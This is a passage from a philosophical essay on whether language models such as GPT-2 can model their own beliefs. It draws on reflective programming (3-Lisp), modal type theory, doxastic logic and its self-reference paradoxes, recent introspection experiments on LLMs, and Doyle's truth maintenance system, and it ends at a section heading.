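The number 4 and the expression "2 + 2" have different types. We can halve the number or ask whether it is even. The expression is a row of three symbols, so we can ask what the middle one is or replace it with a minus sign. It makes no sense to ask for the middle symbol of the number 4. Many programming languages assign a type to every part of a program and reject programs that contain this kind of error.

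A computer normally evaluates an expression as soon as it reaches it. In the programming language Lisp, programmers write 2 + 2 as (+ 2 2), and the computer returns 4. With a quotation mark in front, as in '(+ 2 2), the computer returns the expression itself, which is a list of three items. A program can then count the items, replace the plus sign with a multiplication sign, or keep the expression for later. It can still evaluate the original expression and get 4.

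A program can't recover an expression from its value alone. "2 + 2", "3 + 1" and "8 / 2" all have the value 4, so a program that holds one of these expressions has information that a program holding only the number lacks. But a program needs only the number to sell four tickets.

In the commenter's picture, GPT-2's predictive state is like the number. The model uses the state to predict the next token but has no description of the state to examine. A belief about the belief would be like the quoted expression.

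### Programs that examine themselves

Quotation lets a program examine an expression. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith also wanted programs to be able to examine their own running, so he developed a version of Lisp called 3-Lisp in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes Smith's topic as programs that know about their own text and the context in which they run. Smith called this knowledge "reflection."

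Suppose a program calculates the average price of some books by dividing the total price by the number of books. If there are no books, an ordinary program stops with an error. In 3-Lisp, the programmer can replace the division with a reflective procedure. This procedure receives the expressions for the total and the number of books, the current values of the program's variables, and a representation of what the program would do next with the result. If the number of books is zero, the procedure can detect this, supply a different result and let the program continue.

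An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. In principle, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs every 3-Lisp program, another interpreter runs that one, and so on without end. *3-lisp*, a description of one implementation, explains that a reflective procedure runs one level above the procedure that called it. At that level, the state of the program below is ordinary data. No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but it only has to run the levels that a program uses. Similarly, Davidson's thinker only needs to be able to form a further belief about her beliefs when there is a reason to.

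3-Lisp shows that there is nothing mysterious about a system that uses information about its own state. Such a system can also do most of its work without reflecting, since a 3-Lisp program that never calls a reflective procedure still runs.

### Getting from a value to its code

Rowan Davies and Frank Pfenning's type system for staged computation contains a more exact version of the commenter's point. In staged computation, a program does part of its work by writing another program to run later. For example, given the exponent 3, it might write a program that computes x × x × x for any number x.

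If A is a type, □A (read "box A") is the type of code for an A. The number 4 has the type "number", and the quoted expression "2 + 2" has the type □number. An arrow stands for a function that takes one type of thing and returns another. For every type A, the system has these functions:

□A → A (run the code to get its value)

□A → □□A (turn code into code for that code)

One can also combine code for a function with code for its input. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) points out that the types of these three operations match the axioms of S4, a modal logic that philosophers use to reason about necessity.

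The system has no function A → □A that works for every type. *On the Semantics of Intensionality* (2016) describes □A → A as an interpreter and □A → □□A as a kind of quoting that works only on code, not on a live value in a running program. It adds that the negative results about programs that examine themselves all involve some way of turning a value into code.

The type system rejects a function that takes any x and returns "the code for x". It does this by forbidding quoted code from mentioning ordinary variables, because they get their values only when the program runs. Some types allow a partial workaround. A program that has the number 4 can write the numeral "4", but if the number was computed from "2 + 2", the program can't recover that expression. It usually can't do even this much for a function, because it can apply the function to inputs but can't read its code.

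The restriction applies to the running program, not to the programmer, who can quote any complete expression she has written. Similarly, a researcher with a probe may be able to describe one of a language model's activations, but it doesn't follow that the model can.

If A stands for a predictive state and □A for a description of it that the system can reason about, the commenter is right that there is no general step from A to □A. So having beliefs doesn't guarantee that a model has any grasp of them. But the type system doesn't imply that a value is useless or incomplete without its code. Programs often use numbers and functions without having code for them.

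### Where beliefs differ from code

The analogy with code has limits. Running the code "2 + 2" always gives what it denotes, which is 4, but people can be mistaken about what they believe. Ben may sincerely believe that he believes his sister is a safe driver, yet make an excuse whenever she offers him a lift. If second-order beliefs worked like code, Ben could get the belief that his sister is a safe driver just by running his belief that he has it.

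The code "2 + 2" describes a way to compute 4, whether or not the program currently has a 4 stored anywhere. *Bounded Modal Logic* (2026) notes that quoted code in Davies and Pfenning's system is always closed, meaning it doesn't depend on anything outside itself. By contrast, the belief "I now think the train leaves at ten" is about the thinker's present state, and it becomes false if she changes her mind.

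*Denotation of syntax and metaprogramming in contextual modal type theory (CMTT)* (2012) warns that people often take "code for an A" to mean compiled code, which a machine can run but which is no longer in the original language. It instead reads □A as the language's own syntax. This matters for the analogy because the commenter wanted a system that can reason about its beliefs. A copy of GPT-2's weights on a disk is in one sense a complete description of GPT-2, but GPT-2 can't use it to reason about its beliefs.

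3-Lisp models a belief about one's own belief better than quotation does. A reflective procedure in 3-Lisp receives the program's current values, so it works with information about the program's present state.

### Introspection as an axiom

The logic of belief, called doxastic logic, seems to contradict the commenter. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka founded it in 1962. In this logic, Bp means that an agent believes p, and BBp means that the agent believes that it believes p. The standard version includes two axioms about introspection:

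Bp → BBp (if the agent believes something, it believes that it does)

¬Bp → B¬Bp (if the agent doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't)

The first axiom goes from having a belief to having a belief about that belief, and the type system has no step of this kind.

Caie's *Doxastic Logic* explains how logicians get this result with possible worlds. An agent's beliefs rule out some ways the world could be and leave others open, and the agent believes p if p is true in every world left open. The agent also has beliefs in each of these worlds, and those beliefs leave open worlds of their own. Logicians stipulate that any world left open by those beliefs is also left open by the agent's actual beliefs. So if the agent actually believes p, p is true in all of these further worlds too. The agent therefore believes p in every world it actually leaves open, which is what BBp means. The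 second-order belief follows from a condition on the worlds, and the derivation doesn't describe any process by which the agent examines itself.

The axioms also make the agent infallible about its own beliefs. Suppose it believed that it believed p, but didn't believe p. By the second axiom, it would also believe that it didn't believe p. These two beliefs contradict each other, and the logic assumes that an ideal agent's beliefs are consistent. So such an agent couldn't make Ben's mistake about his sister's driving, although it could still be wrong about the world.

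Caie thinks it is a mistake to ask whether this is really the logic of ideal belief, because the axioms describe one idealisation among several and we can choose another that leaves introspection out. If Caie is right, the logic doesn't conflict with what the commenter said, because it stipulates that an ideal agent has second-order beliefs, while the commenter was talking about whether an actual program has them.

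The axioms are implausible as descriptions of actual thinkers. Few people have ever considered whether the Louvre has an even number of chairs, so few have a belief about it. Yet the second axiom implies that everyone without such a belief believes that they don't believe the number is even. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls this axiom quite controversial, but natural for the hyper-rational agents of computer science and game theory.

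The first axiom has critics too. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues against its counterpart for knowledge, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. Someone who looks at a distant crowd can know that it has more than a hundred people only if she wouldn't easily have been wrong, so there must be comfortably more than a hundred. For her to know that she knows this, the crowd must be larger still, so she may know it without knowing that she knows it.

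*Introspection as an Action in Relational Models* (Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada, 2019) treats introspection as an action that changes what an agent knows. One such action can add a single level, so that an agent who knew something now also knows that she knows it. This suits real systems better, because describing a state takes some computation that a system may not have done.

### What it costs to quote one's beliefs

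In doxastic logic, B is an operator. Like "not", it goes in front of a sentence to make a longer sentence, without quoting the original. Treating belief as a predicate, a phrase like "is long" that applies to the name of a sentence, is closer to the commenter's picture. If ⟨p⟩ is the quotation of the sentence p, we can write Bel⟨p⟩ for "the system believes the sentence p".

The advantage is that a system can then make claims about many beliefs at once. Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, gives the example of an agent who believes that it knows everything a second agent knows. An operator can't express this, or "some of what I believe about the trains is out of date", because it has to be applied to a particular sentence. Thoughts like these would be very useful to a system reviewing its beliefs.

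But a language that can do this can also contain sentences about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) explains the standard method, which gives every sentence a code number so that statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences. If the system can do basic arithmetic, there is then a sentence L for which it can prove

L ↔ ¬Bel⟨L⟩

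In effect, L states that the system doesn't believe L. In 1980, the philosopher Richmond Thomason used self-reference of this kind to show that several natural assumptions about an ideal believer can't all hold:

- It believes of every sentence that if it believes the sentence, the sentence is true.
- It believes whatever follows logically from its beliefs.
- It believes every theorem of arithmetic.
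- If it believes something, it believes that it does.
- It never believes a contradiction.

The contradiction arises as follows:

1. The system reasons, "If I believed L, L would be true. But then I wouldn't believe L, because that is what L states. So I don't believe L."
2. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so the system now believes L.
3. By the assumption about introspection, it believes that it believes L.
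4. It therefore believes both that it believes L and that it doesn't.

The logician Richard Montague had proved a similar result for knowledge in 1963. His proof assumes that whatever the system knows is true, and that the system knows this, but it doesn't need an assumption about introspection.

One could give up the first assumption on Thomason's list, since a sensible thinker should allow that some of her beliefs may be false. But this isn't enough for an agent with perfect introspection. Caie discusses the sentence "I don't believe that this sentence is true". If an ideal agent doesn't believe that the sentence is true, then by the second introspection axiom she believes that she doesn't. But that is what the sentence states, so she has to believe it after all. If she does believe it, she believes both that she doesn't, because that is what it states, and that she does, by the first introspection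 axiom. Caie concludes that a consistent, logically perfect agent can't always know about her own beliefs in the way the first introspection axiom requires. If we drop that axiom, the other requirements are compatible.

Another way to avoid inconsistency is to limit the sentences to which the assumptions apply. Bolander discusses a 1988 result by Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque, who proved that the assumptions are consistent if we apply them only to "regular" sentences, in which the belief predicate always applies to the quotation of a particular formula. "The agent knows Mike's telephone number" is regular, but "The user believes that the system only utters what it believes" isn't, because its predicate applies to anything the system might utter. Later work extended the result to some non-regular sentences, as long as a further condition limits which sentences they are about. The *Self-Reference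 and Paradox* entry notes that restricting the assumptions to regular sentences gives the predicate only the expressive power of the operator, which removes much of the reason for using a predicate.

We can also put beliefs at different levels into different types. One predicate would apply only to sentences about the world, a second to sentences that contain the first predicate, and so on. Nobody could then form L, because L contains the same predicate that would have to apply to it. This is the strongest support logic offers for the commenter's distinction, since it shows that keeping the types apart can prevent real contradictions. But then no single thought can be about all of a thinker's beliefs. Someone who thinks "some of my beliefs are false" could mean her beliefs about the world, or those one level up, but not her beliefs at every level, including this very belief.

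Thomason went much further, according to *Namely-Riders*, and concluded that the results made representational theories of mind inconsistent when fully worked out. Such theories, of which Jerry Fodor's is the best known, hold that thinking operates on something like sentences in the head. His conclusion seems too strong, because no person or language model fits his assumptions. None believes every theorem of arithmetic or everything that follows from its beliefs. The results rule out a believer that is logically perfect and also has complete and trustworthy beliefs about its own beliefs. A system could still be right about many of its beliefs while having nothing useful to think about L.

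*Languages with Self-Reference II* argues that modal operators are no safer than predicates once they have equal means of self-reference. It also stresses that reasoning is a process and that an agent's beliefs change over time. A system that goes through the four steps above in order might first conclude that it doesn't believe L, then withdraw that conclusion when it notices it has come to believe L. It might never settle on an answer, but it needn't accept both answers at once. Changes over time also matter for much more ordinary beliefs, as the hidden-source predictor shows.

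### A record that goes out of date

After a first symbol of 1, that predictor has a credence of 0.69 that its source will be in hidden state A for the next step. Suppose we give it a memory in which it can store sentences, and it stores this one:

"Credence 0.69 that the source is in A, because the last symbol was 1."

The predictor now has both a credence, which is a number it uses to forecast the next symbol, and a record, which is a description of that number and its cause. A program can take the description apart, compare it with others or act on it.

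The next symbol is a 0. The predictor lowers its credence to 0.33 and puts the probability that the following symbol is a 1 at 0.43. If nothing updates the record, it still contains 0.69, and any part of the system that relies on it will put that probability at 0.68. The record is now wrong about both the credence and the last symbol, but it is still the same type, a description of a credence, so a type checker would report no error.

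So a system can have a representation of the right type and still be wrong about itself. The record must depend on the credence to be useful as a belief about it. Programmers face the same problem whenever they store a copy of something that can change. They either update the copy whenever the original changes or look up the original each time they need it. 3-Lisp looks up the original, since a reflective procedure gets the program's current values when it runs.

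The part of the record after "because" must itself depend on what produced the credence. The stated reason was right at first, since a 0 in place of the 1 would have given a credence of 0.27. But after a 0 and then a 1, the credence is 0.57, although the last symbol is again a 1. A system that updated the number but always gave the last symbol as the reason would be right about its credence but would leave out part of the explanation. The commenter wanted a system to understand why it has a belief, and a correct record of the belief alone doesn't provide that.

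### Whether anyone made a type error

The commenter was right that a belief is different from a belief about it, and that having the first doesn't give a system the second. Claiming that GPT-2 knows about its own beliefs merely because it has them would be the mistake the commenter described.

Summers-Stay claimed only that GPT-2 had a roughly correct concept of decapitation. Calling a predictive state a concept describes the state's role in the system. It doesn't equate the state with a description of the state, just as calling 4 a number doesn't equate 4 with the expression "2 + 2".

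The essay makes a type error only if understanding consists of second-order beliefs, or at least requires them. Without that premise, someone can credit GPT-2 with understanding without crediting it with beliefs about its beliefs. Nothing about types supports the premise, so it has to rest on arguments like Davidson's.

The premise may have seemed obvious because the commenter described a belief about a belief as an understanding of one's own predictive capability. A system does need second-order beliefs to understand its own predictive capability, just as it needs beliefs about whales to understand whales, but the essay was about whether GPT-2 understood decapitation.

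The engineer who understands bridges needs no view about her own beliefs. Someone can also know a lot about her own belief while understanding little of its subject. A pupil may know that she believes whales are mammals, that she believes it because her teacher said so, and that her teacher is usually right, yet be unable to say what a mammal is or what else must be true of a whale if it is one.

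### What is left of the dispute

Summers-Stay thought the two of them were just using "understand" differently. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to check this kind of diagnosis. A dispute is verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what some word means. In a classic example from the philosopher William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he doesn't pass in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once we have said this, there is nothing more to find out about the man or the squirrel.

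Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. If they have offered different definitions, we can give each definition its own word. In this case:

- A system understands₁ a subject if it can use what it has learned about the subject to define terms, answer questions and draw conclusions.
- A system understands₂ a subject if it also knows why it has its beliefs about the subject and can use that knowledge in deciding what to do.

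Summers-Stay and the commenter could largely agree that GPT-2 understood₁ some things a little and understood₂ nothing. To that extent, they disagreed only about what "understand" means. A survey of how English speakers use the word might show that Summers-Stay or the commenter was misusing it, but we would learn nothing more about GPT-2.

Chalmers allows an exception for words that express very basic concepts. If we ban "good", people may have no other words for a real moral disagreement. "Understand" doesn't seem to be such a word here, since both sides explained what they meant by it.

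Chalmers also points out that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between some people and substantive between others. Davidson would have rejected the compromise, because he held that a creature without the concept of belief has no beliefs at all, and so can't understand₁ anything. Changing the words doesn't settle that disagreement, which depends on whether his arguments succeed.

Even people who reject Davidson's view can disagree about how much a system can do with understanding₁ alone. It might answer most questions about medicine correctly and still do badly when its sources conflict, because it can't tell which of its beliefs came from an unreliable source. If so, a lack of understanding₂ would lead to mistakes about medicine. Or it might learn to handle such conflicts by thinking only about the sources, as Peacocke suggested people often can. We would have to test systems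 to find out, and the results could differ between subjects.

There is also a factual dispute about whether anything in current models works like an up-to-date version of the predictor's record. The answer doesn't depend on how we define understanding.

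## What a system would need in order to model its own beliefs

Modelling one's own beliefs takes several abilities beyond keeping a record like the predictor's, and a system can have some of them without the others. GPT-2's inconsistency about who was president shows how they differ. Given "The current President of the United States is named", it usually continued with "Barack Obama", but after other prompts it wrote as if Donald Trump were president. Trump was the right answer when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, but the training text came from several years and supported both names. Summers-Stay remarked that a person who found both answers in her mind would come to favour one, whereas GPT-2 has no mechanism to do this.

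Such a mechanism would need:

1. *A signal* that varies with how reliable the belief is.
2. *Control*, so that the signal changes what the system does.
3. *Ownership*, a state that represents the belief as one of the system's own.
4. *Content*, so that the system can tell which belief it is.
5. *Grounds*, a representation of what the belief rests on.
6. *Revision*, the use of all this to change the belief.

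### From a signal to a belief about a belief

A bimetallic strip is made of two metals that expand by different amounts, so it bends as it warms, and its bend is a signal of the temperature. GPT-2 has a signal of this simple kind in its probabilities. Suppose it gives Obama 0.5, Trump 0.4 and everything else 0.1 together, while after "The capital of France is" it gives Paris 0.95. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

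entropy = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over all the options)

If we count "everything else" as one option, the entropy is 1.36 bits for the president and 0.29 bits for the capital.

The spread of GPT-2's probabilities is an imperfect signal of reliability. The probabilities also spread out after "My favourite colour is", where no fact is in doubt. Even the split between the presidents may be a good prediction, because an undated text could come from 2015 or 2017. In that case, the split reflects uncertainty about when the text was written rather than about who holds the office.

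Control is easy to add. Wiring the strip to a boiler makes a thermostat. Summers-Stay found that GPT-2 as released writes with equal confidence about what it knows well and what it barely knows. A programmer could make it print "I'm not sure, but" whenever the entropy is above one bit, and it would then hedge about the president and not about Paris. But the rule only compares the entropy with a threshold, and the word "I" is there only because the programmer typed it. GPT-2 would hedge about its favourite colour too.

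A car's engine warning light illustrates ownership in a simple form. It indicates a fault in the car itself, rather than a hazard on the road, but not which fault. A system at this level could register that one of its own beliefs was shaky and ask for help, without being able to tell that the belief was about the president. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that language models are in roughly this position when researchers alter their activations, because they can detect that something is wrong but can't reliably identify what.

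It isn't obvious what counts as a language model's own belief. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) points out that a model's "I" could refer to its weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. If GPT-2's "I" is its weights, then a single believer has conflicting beliefs about who is president and needs to resolve them. If every run is a separate "I", one run may believe that Obama is president and another that Trump is, and they merely disagree, as two people might. Hao and Ho trained five models on each of these self-descriptions, using only statements about what the model is, then asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the model itself. Models trained to identify with their weights answered yes in 70% of responses, and those trained to identify with the running process never did. So training can affect what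 a model counts as itself, and that determines which beliefs it has to reconcile.

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich describe a simple monitoring mechanism that provides both ownership and content. They picture a person's beliefs as representations in a "belief box". The mechanism copies one of them, puts "I believe that" in front and adds the result to the box. With such a mechanism, GPT-2 would have the beliefs "I believe that Obama is president" and "I believe that Trump is president". If it also knew that there is only one president at a time, it could work out that one of its beliefs was false.

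According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), Alvin Goldman objected that this account doesn't explain how the mechanism distinguishes beliefs from desires. A state is a belief largely because of what it disposes the thinker to do, and a simple copying device can't detect that. Goldman also asked how we know how strong our beliefs are, a question that applies to GPT-2 because it favours "Obama" without being certain. A more basic problem is that GPT-2 has no box of sentences to copy from. Its tendency to write "Obama" is spread across its weights and appears only when a prompt elicits it.

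### How a thinker could find out what it believes

Philosophers disagree about how people get from a belief to the knowledge that they have it, and their theories require different machinery.

David Armstrong compared introspection to perception and called it a "self-scanning process in the brain". The process detects a mental state and produces a second state that represents it. Because the two states are separate, the scan can go wrong, as eyesight can. A language model built like this would need a part that takes the activations behind "Obama" as input and represents them as a belief. Shoemaker's argument that George can't exist was aimed at this theory, since a separate scanner could presumably break and leave a rational person blind to her own beliefs. Amy Kind replied that even if every rational creature can know its own beliefs, it might do so with a scanner.

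David Rosenthal's theory holds that a mental state is conscious when the thinker has a suitable thought that she is in it. We can consider the mechanism it describes without taking a view on what makes a state conscious. Rosenthal's version relies more on concepts than Armstrong's, because nobody can think "I believe that Obama is president" without some concept of belief. It relies less on a scanner, because the thinker only needs to have the thought, and several processes could produce it.

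Peter Carruthers argues that we know our own attitudes by using the same system we use to work out what other people think, which evolved for dealing with others, rather than a separate faculty. When we apply it to ourselves, we have extra evidence, such as inner speech and mental images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) illustrates this kind of view with Krista Lawlor's example of Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". To find out whether she wants another child or is just daydreaming, she imagines holding a newborn and notices that this makes her happy. Some evidence from children fits Carruthers's theory. After an experimenter tricks them, children don't seem able to report their earlier false belief until about the age at which they can attribute false beliefs to other people.

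GPT-2 could use Carruthers's method to find out what it believes about who is president, with the help of a short program that repeats the question ten times and counts the answers. If it answered "Obama" six times and "Trump" four times, that would be a reason to conclude that it was undecided, as it would be for a person. The method requires a memory of the model's own answers and some skill at interpreting what people write, and current models have a lot of that skill. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an opinion piece, argues that models might apply the skill to themselves because developers train them to satisfy users. This training rewards them for anticipating what users expect of them, which requires some picture of themselves. That seems plausible, but a picture of what users expect of an assistant needn't include what the model believes about presidents.

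The simplest method needs no evidence about oneself at all. Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as if they had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the belief to what it is about. Alex Byrne turned the observation into a rule:

If p, believe that you believe that p.

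The rule is safe because you have to take p to be true to apply it, and taking p to be true is believing it. So your conclusion that you believe p is right even when p is false. For example, a system that wrongly takes Obama to be president will be correct when it concludes that it believes he is.

If Byrne is right, a system that can answer questions about the world and has the concept of belief may need nothing else to form many true second-order beliefs. It can tell that a belief is its own and what the belief is without a scanner or any signal of reliability. Byrne's rule and Nichols and Stich's device would look almost the same to a programmer, since both put "I believe that" in front of something, but the device copies an existing belief, while the rule has the system answer the question about the world again.

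That difference causes trouble for the rule. Gertler (2011) argues in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* that considering whether p may create a new belief and so fail to reveal the old one. GPT-2 is an extreme case. If it draws its answer at random from the most likely names, "I believe that Obama is president" may report only that draw, not a lasting belief. The rule also handles partial belief badly, because it turns a leaning towards Obama into an outright belief that he is president. And since GPT-2 produces some answer to almost any question, the rule would almost never lead it to conclude that it had no opinion. Matthew Boyle also objects that moving from "Obama is president" to "I believe that Obama is president" should look unreasonable to the thinker herself, because the first is usually no evidence for the second.

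Byrne can reply that a method may give knowledge without seeming reasonable to whoever uses it. I think this reply works for Byrne's question of how we can know what we believe now, but it doesn't help with GPT-2's conflicting beliefs about who is president. GPT-2 would correctly report that it believes Obama is president after one prompt and that it believes Trump is president after another, and it would never detect the conflict unless it compared the reports. To compare them, it needs something like Carruthers's method or a scanner.

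### What researchers count as introspection

Researchers who study introspection in language models disagree about what to test for, partly because they have different theories of this kind in mind. Their disagreement is clearest in a case about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks the next token. Before the program converts the model's scores into probabilities, it divides each score by the temperature T:

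P(token) = e^(its score / T) / the sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens

If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.66 at temperature 1.5. A higher temperature therefore produces stranger text.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". They count this as a minimal case of introspection. They define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report.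 Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the judgement. They don't count Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem as introspection. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini can't do, and most likely imitated how people describe writing.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. Someone takes your temperature while you sleep, shows you the thermometer when you wake and asks if you have a fever. You can answer correctly, and your state did cause the reading, but you haven't introspected. For a process to count as introspection, they require it to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Anyone can read a sentence about elephants and guess the model's sampling temperature, so a model that does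 this isn't introspecting by their definition.

They also tested four GPT and Gemini models. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when it asked for a factual one, a low temperature, whatever the real setting was. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and their accuracy was no better than chance. A model could have had an advantage in judging its own temperature, because its activations encode a probability for each possible next word as it writes, so it could in principle detect that the program kept picking improbable words. Apparently these models don't use that information. The result is also a problem for Comșa and Shanahan, because a report that follows the wording of the prompt isn't caused by the temperature, even when it is right.

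Whether a model has privileged access to its own states depends on which outside observer it is compared with. If GPT-2 is split between two presidents, an observer can't tell from one answer, but could find out by running it a hundred times and counting the answers. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with an observer who knows only its input and output texts, and uses this definition to test whether models can control their own activations. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, models had seemed able to change their activations on request, but they could have done so by writing a suitable sentence. Aoki and colleagues made each model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and told it to maximise a score, without revealing that a probe computed the score from its activations. Some settings showed a significant effect, but the effects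 were small and inconsistent across four models and three sets of sentences. In one set, the probe's output rose in much the same way even when the scores were random.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description of the internal state must be correct.
- *Grounding*: it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to is accurate but not grounded.
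- *Internality*: the influence must not pass through text the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model must represent the state internally as a state of its own before or while it reports it.

The temperature case fails the internality criterion. To explain the last criterion, Lindsey imagines that researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The report is true and its cause is internal, but the model needn't have registered anything about its own state before saying the word. The stimulation less easily explains a "yes" when researchers ask whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because it favours "love", not "yes". Lindsey treats such answers as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation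 and doesn't claim to have shown one directly.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, explain why even the "yes" may not be enough. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's norm, its overall size, exceeds a threshold. If altering a model tends to make its activations larger, the rule will often be right. It meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition and Lindsey's first three criteria. It may also meet Song and colleagues' standard, since an outsider would need access to the activations to do as well, although they allow for excluding such low-level states. But the rule only detects size. Singh and colleagues require second-order computation, in which the report comes from a state that represents something about another state, such as that it has been tampered with. They compare this to reflection in programming, which 3-Lisp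 provides.

They admit that they have no direct test for this, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest three kinds of better evidence. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to various kinds of abnormality. Other processes should use it, for example to express doubt or check an answer. It should also track tampering even when researchers separate the tampering from its usual signs, by altering a model without enlarging its activations or enlarging them without altering anything else.

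This is close to the requirement that a concept be usable in any thought, applied to thoughts about oneself. The threshold rule has one input and one output, but a system with a real concept of its own belief about Obama could also think that the belief is out of date, that Ben shares it, or that it conflicts with another belief. If so, the rule and a self-model differ partly in degree, because we can keep adding uses to the rule. Singh and colleagues are also deliberately strict. They ask for the kind of capacity Armstrong or Rosenthal described, and they accept that the interpretive kind is easier to have. Comșa and Shanahan had the interpretive kind in mind from the start. So some of the disagreement over the temperature case is about which kind of self-knowledge should be called "introspection", though whether the models' reports were reliable is a question of fact.

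### Programs that keep their reasons

None of these criteria requires a system to know why it believes what it does. Long before language models, programmers had built systems that recorded the reasons for their results. In a spreadsheet, for example, a cell can hold both a number and the formula that produced it, and the number changes when the formula's inputs do. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that does something similar for beliefs.

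Doyle's program stores each possible belief together with its justifications. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. A justification can depend on some beliefs being in and on others being out. This lets the program make assumptions, which it holds for as long as nothing counts against them. Suppose it has read two articles about the president:

| Possible belief | Justification | At first | After a check of the dates |
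|---|---|---|---|
| Obama is president | Article 1 names Obama, and "article 1 is out of date" is out | in | out |
| Trump is president | Article 2 names Trump, and "article 2 is out of date" is out | in | in |
| Article 1 is out of date | None at first, then that it is from 2015 and article 2 is from 2017 | out | in |
| There is a contradiction | Both names are in | in | out |

When a contradiction arises, the program follows the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and gives one of them up. Here, the assumptions are that each of the two articles is up to date. Without the dates, the program may choose arbitrarily, but it will no longer keep both assumptions. Once it has the dates, it retracts "Obama is president" and everything that depended on it, such as a belief about who will give the next State of the Union address.

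This program stores the grounds for its beliefs and can revise those beliefs. Its record doesn't become outdated as the predictor's did, because the stored justifications determine what the program believes and are therefore its actual reasons. GPT-2 has no such record, since its training kept no list of which texts had made "Obama" more likely.

In "Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States", written in the mid-1990s, John McCarthy proposed that a robot should hold sentences about its own beliefs in a logical language, and reason with them as it reasons with sentences about the world. By "conscious" he meant having certain facts about one's own state of mind, and he was interested in what a robot needs for intelligent behaviour. He wanted the robot to keep a pedigree for each belief, so that it could revise the belief if something it was based on turned out to be wrong. He noted that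 systems like Doyle's already kept pedigrees, but not as sentences the system could use in reasoning. Doyle's program can put "Obama is president" out when article 1 turns out to be old. The robot McCarthy proposed could also conclude that many of its beliefs about politicians come from old articles and that it should check them all, which Doyle's program can't do.

McCarthy also wanted the robot to recognise when it doesn't know something and has to look it up. Using an idea of Kurt Gödel's, the robot can show that a statement doesn't follow from its memory by showing that everything in memory is consistent with the statement being false. Suppose it has stored that Obama was president in 2015 and Trump in 2017, but nothing about this year. It can describe two situations that fit everything in memory, one in which Trump is still president and one in which someone else is. So the answer doesn't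 follow from its memory, and thinking harder won't help. Byrne's rule couldn't lead to this conclusion. But McCarthy's method requires the robot to reason about its memory as a whole, which is feasible for a short list of sentences and very hard for a large body of common-sense knowledge. McCarthy acknowledged that no existing program had the kind of consciousness he described, though some had parts of it.

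### Whether keeping a reason is understanding it

Doyle's program would work just as well if we replaced its beliefs with the labels N1 to N4. It uses only the record of which labels depend on which, and no information about articles or presidents. Another program supplies the justifications, and Doyle's stores and follows them but can't evaluate whether they are good reasons. If the other program had made the belief in Obama depend on article 1 not being printed in blue ink, Doyle's would have dropped the belief when told that the ink was blue.

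To understand a reason, a system must be able to assess it. For example, it should be able to work out that an article's age matters for who is president but hardly at all for what the capital of France is, because countries change presidents much more often than capitals. McCarthy's robot could do this if it knew enough about elections, capitals and newspapers, and could then criticise its reasons in something like Burge's sense. Storing the pedigree as a sentence lets the robot apply this knowledge to its own beliefs, but doesn't supply the knowledge.

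No system could represent all its reasons, because every reasoner has to take some steps without first representing what justifies them. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Lewis Carroll imagined a reasoner who accepts some premises but won't draw the conclusion until the rule that connects them is written down as a further premise. Once it is, the reasoner asks for another rule connecting the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end, so the reasoner never reaches the conclusion.

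Doyle's program therefore falls short of what the LessWrong commenter wanted. It uses its reasons to decide what to believe but doesn't understand any of them. A language model might have the opposite problem, knowing a great deal about why old articles are a bad guide to who is president but having no access to what made it write "Obama".

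## Whether language models can tell what they believe

Before a model could explain what made it write "Obama", it would have to be able to tell that it leans towards Obama. Researchers have looked for this ability and for simpler ones it might depend on, such as following what another person believes. In most of their tests, a model can often get the right answer from what it knows about the world, without representing any belief of its own.

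### Following what characters believe

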